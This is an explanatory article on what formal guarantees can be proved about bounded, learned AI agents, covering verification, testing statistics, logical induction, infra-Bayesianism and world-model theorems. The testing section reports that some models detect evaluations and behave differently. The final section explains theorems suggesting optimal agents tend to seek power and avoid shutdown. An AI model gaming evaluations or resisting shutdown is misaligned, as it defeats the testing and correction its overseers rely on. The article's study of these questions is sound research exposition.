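# Formal Analysis of Bounded, Learned Agents and the Guarantees It Can Give About Advanced AI

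## What are bounded, learned decision procedures, and what counts as a guarantee about them?

An artificial agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program, a self-driving car, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. In most advanced AI systems, the policy is a learned decision procedure, meaning that it was found by a training process rather than written by a person. These systems are also bounded agents, because they run on real hardware with limited time, memory and computation for each decision.

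Most theorems about rational choice concern an ideal agent, which maximises expected utility with unlimited computation. Formal work on bounded, learned agents is meant to produce results that hold without that idealisation. A guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds for stated systems, environments and times, with certainty or with a stated probability. Engineers have long had guarantees for circuits and communication protocols, but they are much harder to obtain for large trained systems.

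### Agents, environments and the ideal agent

The basic definitions can follow Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. An environment has a set of possible states. At each step the agent receives an observation, which depends on the current state but may reveal only part of it, and then acts. A transition function gives the next state from the current state and the action. For a self-driving car, the state includes the position and speed of every nearby vehicle, the observation is what the cameras pick up, and the actions are steering, accelerating and braking.

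Russell and Subramanian keep their environment deterministic for simplicity. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, normally uses a Markov decision process instead. In this process, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, a robot that drives forward on a wet floor might advance with probability 0.95 and slip with probability 0.05. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*).

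Utility is a number attached to a whole history of states. Russell and Subramanian place it outside the agent: it defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not contain any representation of it. Suppose the designer is unsure which environment E the agent will face and gives each one a probability p(E). The value of a policy f is then

V(f) = Σ p(E) · U(history that f produces in E),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. The ideal agent has the policy with the highest value among all functions from observation histories to actions. It need not be omniscient, since it only has to do as well as its observations allow. It does have to find the best action instantly.

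### What limited computation and training change

No real program meets that last demand outside trivial environments. A chess program could in principle choose the right move by searching every line of play to the end, but Russell and Subramanian remark that this might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program would lose on time under tournament rules. They therefore separate computable policies, for which some program eventually returns the right action, from the far smaller set of feasible policies, for which a program on the given machine returns it when it is needed.

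The bounded-optimal agent replaces the ideal agent. Its program has the highest value among all programs that the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of about 67 million different programs. At least one of them must have the best expected tournament score, although nobody knows which. The best choice depends on the hardware and the time available. For example, suppose three procedures have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. The bounded-optimal program runs the five-second procedure alone if the deadline is known to be six seconds, and the seven-second one if it is eight. Limits on computation also affect what an agent can believe, because a bounded agent cannot work out every logical consequence of what it knows.

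Learning is a separate matter. A hand-written chess program is bounded without being learned, and its author can explain what each part is for. Most learned policies today are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights or parameters. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of pixels. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer might produce a score for each available action. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples, and calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which changes to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The training program takes a small step the opposite way,

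θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands or millions of times, and the policy is whatever function the final weights compute.

A learned policy is transparent in one sense, since anyone who has the weights can compute its output on any input, but it has no design document. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, contrast this with traditional verification, where the system is a C program or a circuit description and the main modelling task is to remove irrelevant detail. With a trained network, it is unclear which details are irrelevant. They add that a system that keeps learning in use can change after it has been verified.

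The training data are also finite. Many settings of the weights give nearly the same outputs on the training examples but different outputs elsewhere, and training ends at one of them with no record of why. Any claim about new situations therefore needs an assumption that connects them to the old ones. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training or testing and those in use, can make that assumption false.

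### The parts of a guarantee

A formal verifier takes three inputs, which Seshia and colleagues list as a model of the system, a model of the environment and the property to check. A specification is a precise statement of the property. The verifier outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. Some tools also provide a certificate with a yes. A certificate is a finite object that is hard to find but easy to check, and if it is valid, the property holds.

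The environment model contains the assumptions. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) notes that for a device driver, the environment might be a model of the operating system, which has a well-defined interface. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. A modeller can be cautious and allow the other cars to do almost anything, but then the verifier reports so many impossible accidents that its output is useless.

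A claim about an agent also needs a horizon, which is the number of steps over which the claim is meant to hold, and a level of confidence. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that nobody ever knows a claim about a real system's reliability with certainty, because the assumptions and the evidence are open to doubt, and they recommend stating the claim together with the confidence that the evidence supports.

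An example from Marzari and colleagues has all five parts. A network in a small robot takes laser distance readings and the direction of a goal, and scores three actions: forward, left and right. The system is that network with its current weights. The property is that forward never gets the highest score. The environment is the set of readings within a small distance ε of the reading for an obstacle directly ahead, to allow for sensor noise. The horizon is one decision, and a proof would hold for every reading in the set.

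Such a proof does not establish that the robot never crashes. That would require proving that the robot avoids collision from every starting state in some set and at every later time, which takes a model of how the robot moves as well as the network. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every single step and still fail over a long run, because small errors compound and the policy's actions determine which states it meets next. A proof about one set of weights also does not carry over to the next version of the network.

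Properties over time come in two basic types, safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states. It is a safety property if every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into any sequence in the set. "The robot never hits a wall" is a safety property because nothing that happens after a collision can make the run acceptable. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, which is defined formally as every finite beginning having some continuation that is in the set. "The robot eventually reaches its dock" is a liveness property because the robot might still arrive, however long it has taken so far.

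A finite record can therefore refute a safety property but never a liveness property. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "the robot reaches its dock within 1,000 steps" is a safety property, because a record of 1,000 steps without arrival refutes it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. "The robot reaches its dock and hits nothing on the way" combines the liveness requirement of reaching the dock with the safety requirement of hitting nothing on the way. To prove a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove a liveness property, one typically looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever.

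Requirements about how often something happens fit neither type. For example, "fewer than one run in a thousand ends in a collision" is a requirement on the whole distribution of runs, so no single run can violate it.

### Proofs, bounds, limits and estimates

A worst-case proof covers every case in the stated set, however rare. Its reliability depends on the verifier. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete verifier always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Trust depends on soundness, because an incomplete verifier only leaves some questions open. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a correct proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may differ from the real product and environment.

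A probabilistic bound allows some failures and limits how likely they are. It often contains two easily confused probabilities. In the statement "with 95% confidence, the policy fails on at most 0.1% of inputs", the 0.1% refers to the inputs the policy will receive, and the 95% refers to the random draw of the sample used to calculate the bound. Both probabilities depend on how the inputs arise.

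Limit results describe what happens as some quantity, such as the amount of data or computing time, grows without end. Russell and Subramanian define one such standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. It generalises optimality in complexity theory, where an algorithm can count as optimal if its running time grows no faster than necessary as problems get larger, up to a constant factor that may be enormous. Without a rate of convergence or an explicit constant, a limit result gives no assurance about a particular machine at a particular time.

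Estimates can be more informative than any of these and still guarantee nothing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measured the probability that each query in a modest sample would produce a harmful answer, then extended the trend in the ten highest scores derived from those probabilities to predict the risk from the worst query in a much larger set. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect the trend, but no theorem ensures that a particular model follows it. Across the paper's tests of worst-query risk, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the error that matters for safety.

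### What failure-free tests can establish

The most familiar evidence about any system is that people tried it and it worked. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the formal version as a well-established technique, with mechanical and electrical engineering as typical fields of use. The calculation is short. If a system fails each test independently with probability p, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, one can reject at 95% confidence every value of p for which that probability is below 5%. The values that remain satisfy

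p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the exact counts: 29 tests without a failure bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. Even after 2,995 such tests, we cannot tell whether the true rate is zero or one in ten thousand.

Even a small chance of failure at each step makes failure likely over enough steps. If the chance of failure at each step is p, given no failure so far, the chance of at least one failure in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million and n at one million, this is about 63%. An agent that takes one action per second reaches a million steps in under twelve days. The table combines the two calculations.

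| Failure-free tests | Bound on failure rate (95% confidence) | Chance of a failure within a million steps, if the rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% |

Showing by testing alone that a million-step run will probably go well therefore requires many times more failure-free test steps than the run contains. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with a Bayesian argument. For an observer who starts with a particular kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving t more hours, so it has an even chance of lasting another t₀ hours. They were considering the requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per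 hour. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours of testing, which would take over 100,000 years on a single machine. Strong prior beliefs would shorten the testing, but the confidence would then come mostly from those beliefs.

Debugging does not remove the difficulty, because faults that often cause errors tend to show up and get fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

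Computers have since made testing far cheaper, and an AI developer can run many copies of a system at once. Use has also grown. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets for language models at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means a million failures daily. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that once tests are plentiful, other doubts limit confidence in the results, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the results are trustworthy.

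All of these figures assume that tests are independent and resemble real use. Both assumptions are doubtful for learned systems. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* raises the possibility that developers tuned the system to pass the test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some current models can also distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, even 300 million tests without a failure bound only its failure rate in tests, not in real use.

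## Why do theorems about ideal agents not carry over to bounded ones?

The ideal agent of decision theory knows every mathematical truth that bears on its choice, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example of a choice where this assumption is unrealistic. An agent can take a guaranteed payment of 0.6, or a payment equal to the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, the agent should calculate the digit and choose accordingly. That calculation is probably intractable. A sensible person would treat the digit like a coin toss, value the bet at 0.5 and take the 0.6, but the theory does not allow this reasoning.

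The obstacle is the rule of probability that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is 1. Then this is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) makes this point with a similar example. More observations would settle how an unseen coin landed, but uncertainty about the digit can be settled only by more thinking, which the ideal agent has already done.

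The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability is that a person whose beliefs break them would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can construct one by knowing a single logical fact that the other person does not. No bounded agent can know every logical fact, so theorems that assume an agent can never be exploited this way do not apply to any real machine.

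More computing power would not always help. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a choice between two options. The first pays 0.5. The second pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient, deterministic agent knows which option it will take, and therefore what the second is worth. But whichever option it takes, the other would have paid more, so no such agent can choose optimally.

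### An agent inside its own world

The most extreme ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. It considers every computable environment at once and chooses the action

a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k, r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m, r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the present step and m the last one. The final sum runs over every program q that produces exactly those observations and rewards in response to those actions. A program of length ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each additional bit halves its weight. AIXI chooses actions to maximize expected total reward, treating simpler worlds as more likely.

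No program can compute AIXI's formula, and AIXI considers only computable environments, so it never considers a world that contains AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts such an agent with an embedded one, which is part of the world it acts on. A robot's computer is a physical object in the room, so a complete model of the room would have to include the computer and the model stored on it. The agent would need a self-model as big as itself, with no space left for the rest of the world. In a 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy said that an agent that tries to model itself perfectly enters an infinite loop.

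This undermines realizability, an assumption behind many theorems about learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and gives each a prior probability. Realizability means that the true environment is one of them. Some results about prediction hold without it. If hypothesis h has prior probability π(h), the learner's total prediction loss, measured in bits, exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/π(h)). For a prior of one in a million, this bound is about 20 bits over the whole run, whether or not h is true.

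Many other guarantees fail, however, when the truth is not among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three, and the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. The odds never settle, and the learner repeatedly switches between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other. Demski and Garrabrant list such oscillation among the possible failures, along with badly wrong averages and mistaken causal structure. They add that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

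They also argue that embedded agents face problems "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves. The standard way to evaluate an action is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that action. But an agent that has read its own program and knows it will take a five-dollar bill gives probability zero to taking the ten-dollar bill beside it, so evaluating that action requires dividing zero by zero. A better approximation to AIXI would not remove this difficulty.

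### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian doubted that a bounded agent does best by coming as close to the ideal as its hardware allows, though they called their view unproven. Their toy example shows how this approach can fail. The three procedures described earlier have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. If computation were instant, the third procedure would be best. On the real machine, it finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the first procedure and then the second has a value of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence does better.

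Bounded optimality, the standard introduced earlier, therefore compares whole programs:

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**).

Here L_M is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V is a program's expected utility over the environments in **E**.

Russell and Subramanian constructed such programs for a simulated mail sorter. The machine reads the postcode on a letter and must send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next one arrives. Arrival times are unpredictable. The designer can choose from 40 neural networks, and the slower ones are more accurate. An optimal sequence runs a quick network first, in case the next letter comes early, and then slower ones that improve on its answer if there is time. At about six letters a minute, the rate at which the sorter performed best, this sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The proof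 of optimality covers only sequences of ready-made procedures, which are a tiny part of what a computer can run.

For larger spaces of programs the authors proposed asymptotic bounded optimality, the weaker standard mentioned earlier. A program l meets it if there are constants k and n₀ such that

V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀. V* is the program's value in the worst environment of complexity n, and kM is the same machine made k times faster. The program may thus need better hardware to match its rivals, but only by a fixed factor.

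This slack makes general constructions possible. Suppose the deadline is unknown, and a program runs the best procedures for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. If the deadline turns out to be t seconds, the first procedure designed for at least t seconds takes less than 2t, and all the procedures up to and including it take less than 4t in total. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes them in time. A factor of four is small, but the definition allows any constant factor, and it also allows any behaviour in environments simpler than n₀.

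Bounded optimality describes a program that somebody ought to build, whereas a guarantee about an existing AI system has to cover the network that training actually produced. Training also searches among programs that the hardware can hold, but nothing in the definition of bounded optimality implies that it finds the best one, or even a good one.

Russell and Subramanian prove one theorem about learned parts. Suppose that for each running time, a learning algorithm finds a procedure whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible and estimates that reward to within ε_q. Then a program assembled from the learned procedures falls short of the bounded-optimal sequence by at most ε + 2ε_q, with a probability that depends on how reliable the learning steps are. A hand-written algorithm assembles the parts, and the theorem assumes that training succeeded on each one and that the situations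 come from a fixed distribution. For a single large network trained from start to finish, whether training succeeded is what we need to establish, so we can't assume it.

### Paying for computation

Instead of assuming a fixed machine, one can let the agent choose how long to compute and subtract a penalty for computation from its payoff. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) gives the example of a person who must tell whether a number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and saying "pass" earns $1. Someone who considers both answers equally likely should pass. A rough test that is right 90% of the time is worth $800 on average, minus the penalty for running it. A perfect test might take so long that it is worth less than the rough one.

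In the formal model, the agent chooses a Turing machine, which is a mathematical description of a program. The value of machine M is

Σ Pr(s, t) · u(s, t, O(M, s, t), C(M, s, t)),

where t is the input, O is the machine's output and C is its cost, such as its running time. The state s covers everything the agent is unsure about, including mathematics. Some states are therefore impossible, such as one in which a composite number is prime. This is how the model avoids logical omniscience: the agent can give probability 2/3 to a program's being right without knowing what it will output.

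The model can make odd behaviour look reasonable. Suppose a person must guess a hidden bit from a series of noisy signals, and reading each signal takes a little effort. After a certain number of signals, the next one is not worth the effort of reading, so the best policy ignores all later evidence. Two people with different starting beliefs can then read the same evidence and stop at opposite conclusions. Halpern and colleagues use this to explain why first impressions matter so much. They also discuss agents with a fixed number of memory states, and describe a family of simple ones whose payoff comes arbitrarily close to optimal as the number of states grows, provided the world changes rarely enough.

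However, choosing the best Turing machine is itself a hard computation, and the model does not count it against the agent. Russell and Subramanian had raised a similar objection to earlier theories in which an agent optimises its own deliberation, because deciding what to compute can be harder than the original problem. The model also does not describe training. A training program trades accuracy against running time only if the developer builds that trade-off into the loss or the network's design. Showing that a network's behaviour would be optimal under some penalty on computation does not show that training selected the network for that reason.

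### Beliefs that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction replaces the Dutch book with a test that a computer can pass. Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The reasoner publishes new prices every day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader is efficient if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

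A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. "Possible" here means consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits. Suppose a reasoner always gave 30% to the claim that the n-th decimal digit of π is a 7. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader could sell shares in these claims and gain about 20 cents per share on average. A logical inductor's probability must therefore approach 10%, provided no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

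"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The algorithm lists all efficient traders, limits the budget of each and merges them into one trading firm. On day n, it searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore never exceeds one dollar. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm's gain would grow without limit, so no such trader exists.

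Several results follow from the criterion alone. The price of every statement converges, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the rules of probability. They equal 1 for every provable statement and lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every statement the theory can neither prove nor refute.

We can't infer from this how good the reasoner's beliefs are on a given date. Replacing the first million days of prices with nonsense would still leave a logical inductor, because no trader can earn an unlimited amount in a million days. The criterion is a liveness property, since every finite history of prices has a continuation that satisfies it. No finite record of a system's beliefs could therefore show that the system violates the criterion.

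There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any margin ε, a date after which the price must exceed 1 − ε if the statement is provable. One could then search for a proof while also checking whether, for some ε, the price is at or below 1 − ε after the corresponding date. One of these searches would eventually succeed and settle whether the statement is provable. But no program can decide provability for every statement in a theory rich enough to describe computation, so no program can compute the dates.

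*Logical Induction* describes its account as theoretically interesting but impractical, partly because the algorithm wastes resources and does not choose what to reason about. A trained network cannot be a logical inductor if its weights are fixed and it gives each statement the same probability every day. A logical inductor's probabilities converge to 1 for provable statements and to less than 1 for all others, so the network's unchanging probabilities would already have to equal those limits. The network would then separate provable statements from all others, which no program can do.

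### Learning to choose without omniscience

A logical inductor has beliefs but makes no decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues adapted the idea to an agent that faces an endless series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

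- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it, and the tests must show rewards falling short of the promises by an amount that grows without limit.

Consider again a bet on digits of π. At step t, the agent can take a known payment x_t or bet on the 2ᵗ-th binary digit. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x_t. This promise always holds, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than one half. If the digits look random to the agent, this promise will also hold up in tests. The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x_t and one half, and the first condition requires it to earn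 that much on average. To do so, it must almost always bet when x_t is below one half and almost always take the payment when x_t is above one half. By the same reasoning, the agent almost always takes the certain 0.5 in the self-referring offer.

The paper also constructs such an agent. For each decision, the hypotheses bid the reward they predict they will earn if they make it. The winner makes the decision, pays its bid and keeps the actual reward. Hypotheses that predict too much run out of money, although a small, shrinking allowance lets them try again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses, and the paper proves that the same amount would not be enough.

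Like logical induction, this theory concerns the long run, so an agent can choose badly for its first billion steps and still meet both conditions. It may also have to keep testing bad advice, which is tolerable if a mistake loses one step's reward but not if the mistake is irreversible. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory could show how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem, and that a rational learner is a more modest goal. They leave open whether the theory can help build better real systems. The theory does not describe a typical trained network, which uses a bounded amount of computation on each decision and, once its weights are fixed, has no procedure for testing every efficient hypothesis forever.

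### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

Infra-Bayesianism addresses the failure of realizability. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes it as a theory for analysing learning agents when one cannot assume that the true environment is among their hypotheses. It allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. The agent then needs only a set that contains the true distribution, which is far easier to find than the distribution itself. For instance, a hypothesis might specify how a door responds to being pushed and leave open everything about the people in the room.

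The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions within a set, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. It judges each policy by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Suppose that one action gives a certain reward of 0.5, and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9, and otherwise 0. A Bayesian who averages evenly over that range values the second action at 0.65 and takes it. An infra-Bayesian agent values it at 0.4 and takes the certain reward. If the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case value is a lower bound on the agent's expected reward.

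Learning complicates this rule, because an observation can change which distribution is the worst, and the agent might then abandon a plan that was best from the start. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain the remedy. Each element of a hypothesis is a pair (λμ, b), which gives a reward function f the value

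λ · E_μ[f] + b.

Here μ is a probability distribution and λ is its weight. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the value it had expected from them to the offset b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the original plan. If every hypothesis contains a single distribution, the procedure reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

Theorists have begun to derive guarantees for such agents. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends existing regret-bounding methods to hypotheses that are sets of distributions. Regret is an agent's shortfall against the best available policy. Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation, for problems with finitely many outcomes in which one choice does not affect the next situation. In a test with Knightian uncertainty, their agent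 had lower worst-case regret than classical learning agents.

The guarantee depends on which environments the sets include. The lower bound can be false if a set leaves out the true environment. If a set includes every possible environment, the bound is true, but the worst case is usually so bad that it gives no reason to prefer one action to another. The guarantee also holds only for agents that update and choose in this way. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its average loss on examples, which gives no reason to expect the resulting network to maximise a worst-case value.

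## What can be inferred about a learned agent from what it does?

The guarantees of logical induction and infra-Bayesianism apply only to agents that reason in a prescribed way. Other theorems assume only that an agent is competent, meaning it succeeds at certain tasks often enough. Testers can measure competence without knowing how an agent works, so these theorems could in principle apply to a trained network.

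### World models in competent agents

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its environment responds to actions. This world model estimates the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) for every state s, action a and next state s′. The theorem holds for any architecture and training method.

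The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. Instead, a tester gives the agent goals. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. The tester can chain such goals into a sequence and join sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs in order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

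A bounded goal-conditioned agent is a policy that takes the goal as an input and satisfies

Pr(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · max_π Pr(π achieves ψ)

for every goal ψ of depth at most n. The number δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The definition does not require the agent to have coherent beliefs or to maximise utility.

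The proof gives a procedure for extracting the transition probabilities. Suppose a tester wants to know the probability p that a robot advances when it drives forward from a wet doorway. The tester offers the robot an either-or goal:

- press the red button, then drive forward from the doorway 25 times and advance at most k times; or
- press the blue button, then drive forward from the doorway 25 times and advance more than k times.

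After pressing a button, the robot can only return to the doorway and keep trying, so its chance of success depends on which alternative it chose. Let X be the number of times it advances. If it presses red, the definition implies that

Pr(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) · Pr(X > k).

The tester repeats the query with larger and larger k until the robot switches from blue to red. The switch occurs near the median of X, so dividing that value of k by 25 gives an estimate of p.

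Suppose p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The chance of advancing at most 11 times is about 34%, and the chance of advancing more than that is about 66%, so the robot must press blue when k is 11. By symmetry, it must press red when k is 13. It therefore switches from blue to red when k is 12 or 13, and the estimate is 0.48 or 0.52.

Each attempt adds two sub-goals, and pressing the button adds one, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. The general bound on the error of the estimate P̂ is

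|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105. The error in the example is much smaller because the proof uses a general inequality that is loose in this case. For any δ below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 would need to handle goals of depth 451 to give the same bound.

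The result is weaker for rare events. If an accident happens 2% of the time, 25 attempts are still more likely than not to produce no accidents, so an optimal agent answers all the 25-attempt queries as it would if accidents never happened. Agents can therefore be highly competent by this definition without having learned the probabilities that matter most for safety.

Richens and colleagues also proved that nothing can be extracted from myopic agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. An optimal myopic agent's policy is therefore compatible with every value of a given transition probability from 0 to 1.

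### Assumptions and evidence

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions. For agents that randomise, the proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent with a higher failure rate could choose between the alternatives by tossing a coin. The bound is also looser, at about 0.19 instead of 0.105 in the example above.

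The extended theorem covers even an agent that observes nothing. The goals refer to the true states of the environment, so the agent must know the probabilities to choose the more likely alternative. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

The assumption that every state can be reached from every other is harder to defend, because it excludes irreversible events such as a death or the destruction of the robot. The competence assumption is also demanding. It requires the agent to be competent at every goal up to a certain depth, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

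Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. For goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which made the theorem's bound useless. Each agent planned with an explicit world model learned from the data, so the experiment showed that the procedure can recover such a model from behaviour, but did not test whether agents without an explicit model acquire an implicit one.

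Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use extracted models to check the plans of agents that know more than their supervisors. They add that the theorem does not show that an agent plans with the model. The model also contains no information about what the agent will try to achieve when nobody gives it a goal.

### Power-seeking theorems

The power-seeking theorems concern what one can predict about an agent whose goal is unknown. The best known are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019), which defines a state's power as, roughly, the average value an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions.

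Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to outcome A. The right path leads to a room where the agent can choose B or C. Suppose also that the reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The left path is then worth 1/2 on average, and the right path is worth 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent goes right with probability 2/3.

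The theorems do not assume that rewards are random. Take any three different rewards and assign them to A, B and C in all six possible ways. A gets the highest reward in two of the assignments, and B or C gets it in the other four. Optimal policies "tend to" go right in the sense that going right is optimal for more of the rearranged reward functions than going left. The same argument applies to an agent that can be shut down, if shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leaves many outcomes reachable.

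The conclusion has exceptions, so it is not true by definition. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* describes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first is no more likely to be optimal.

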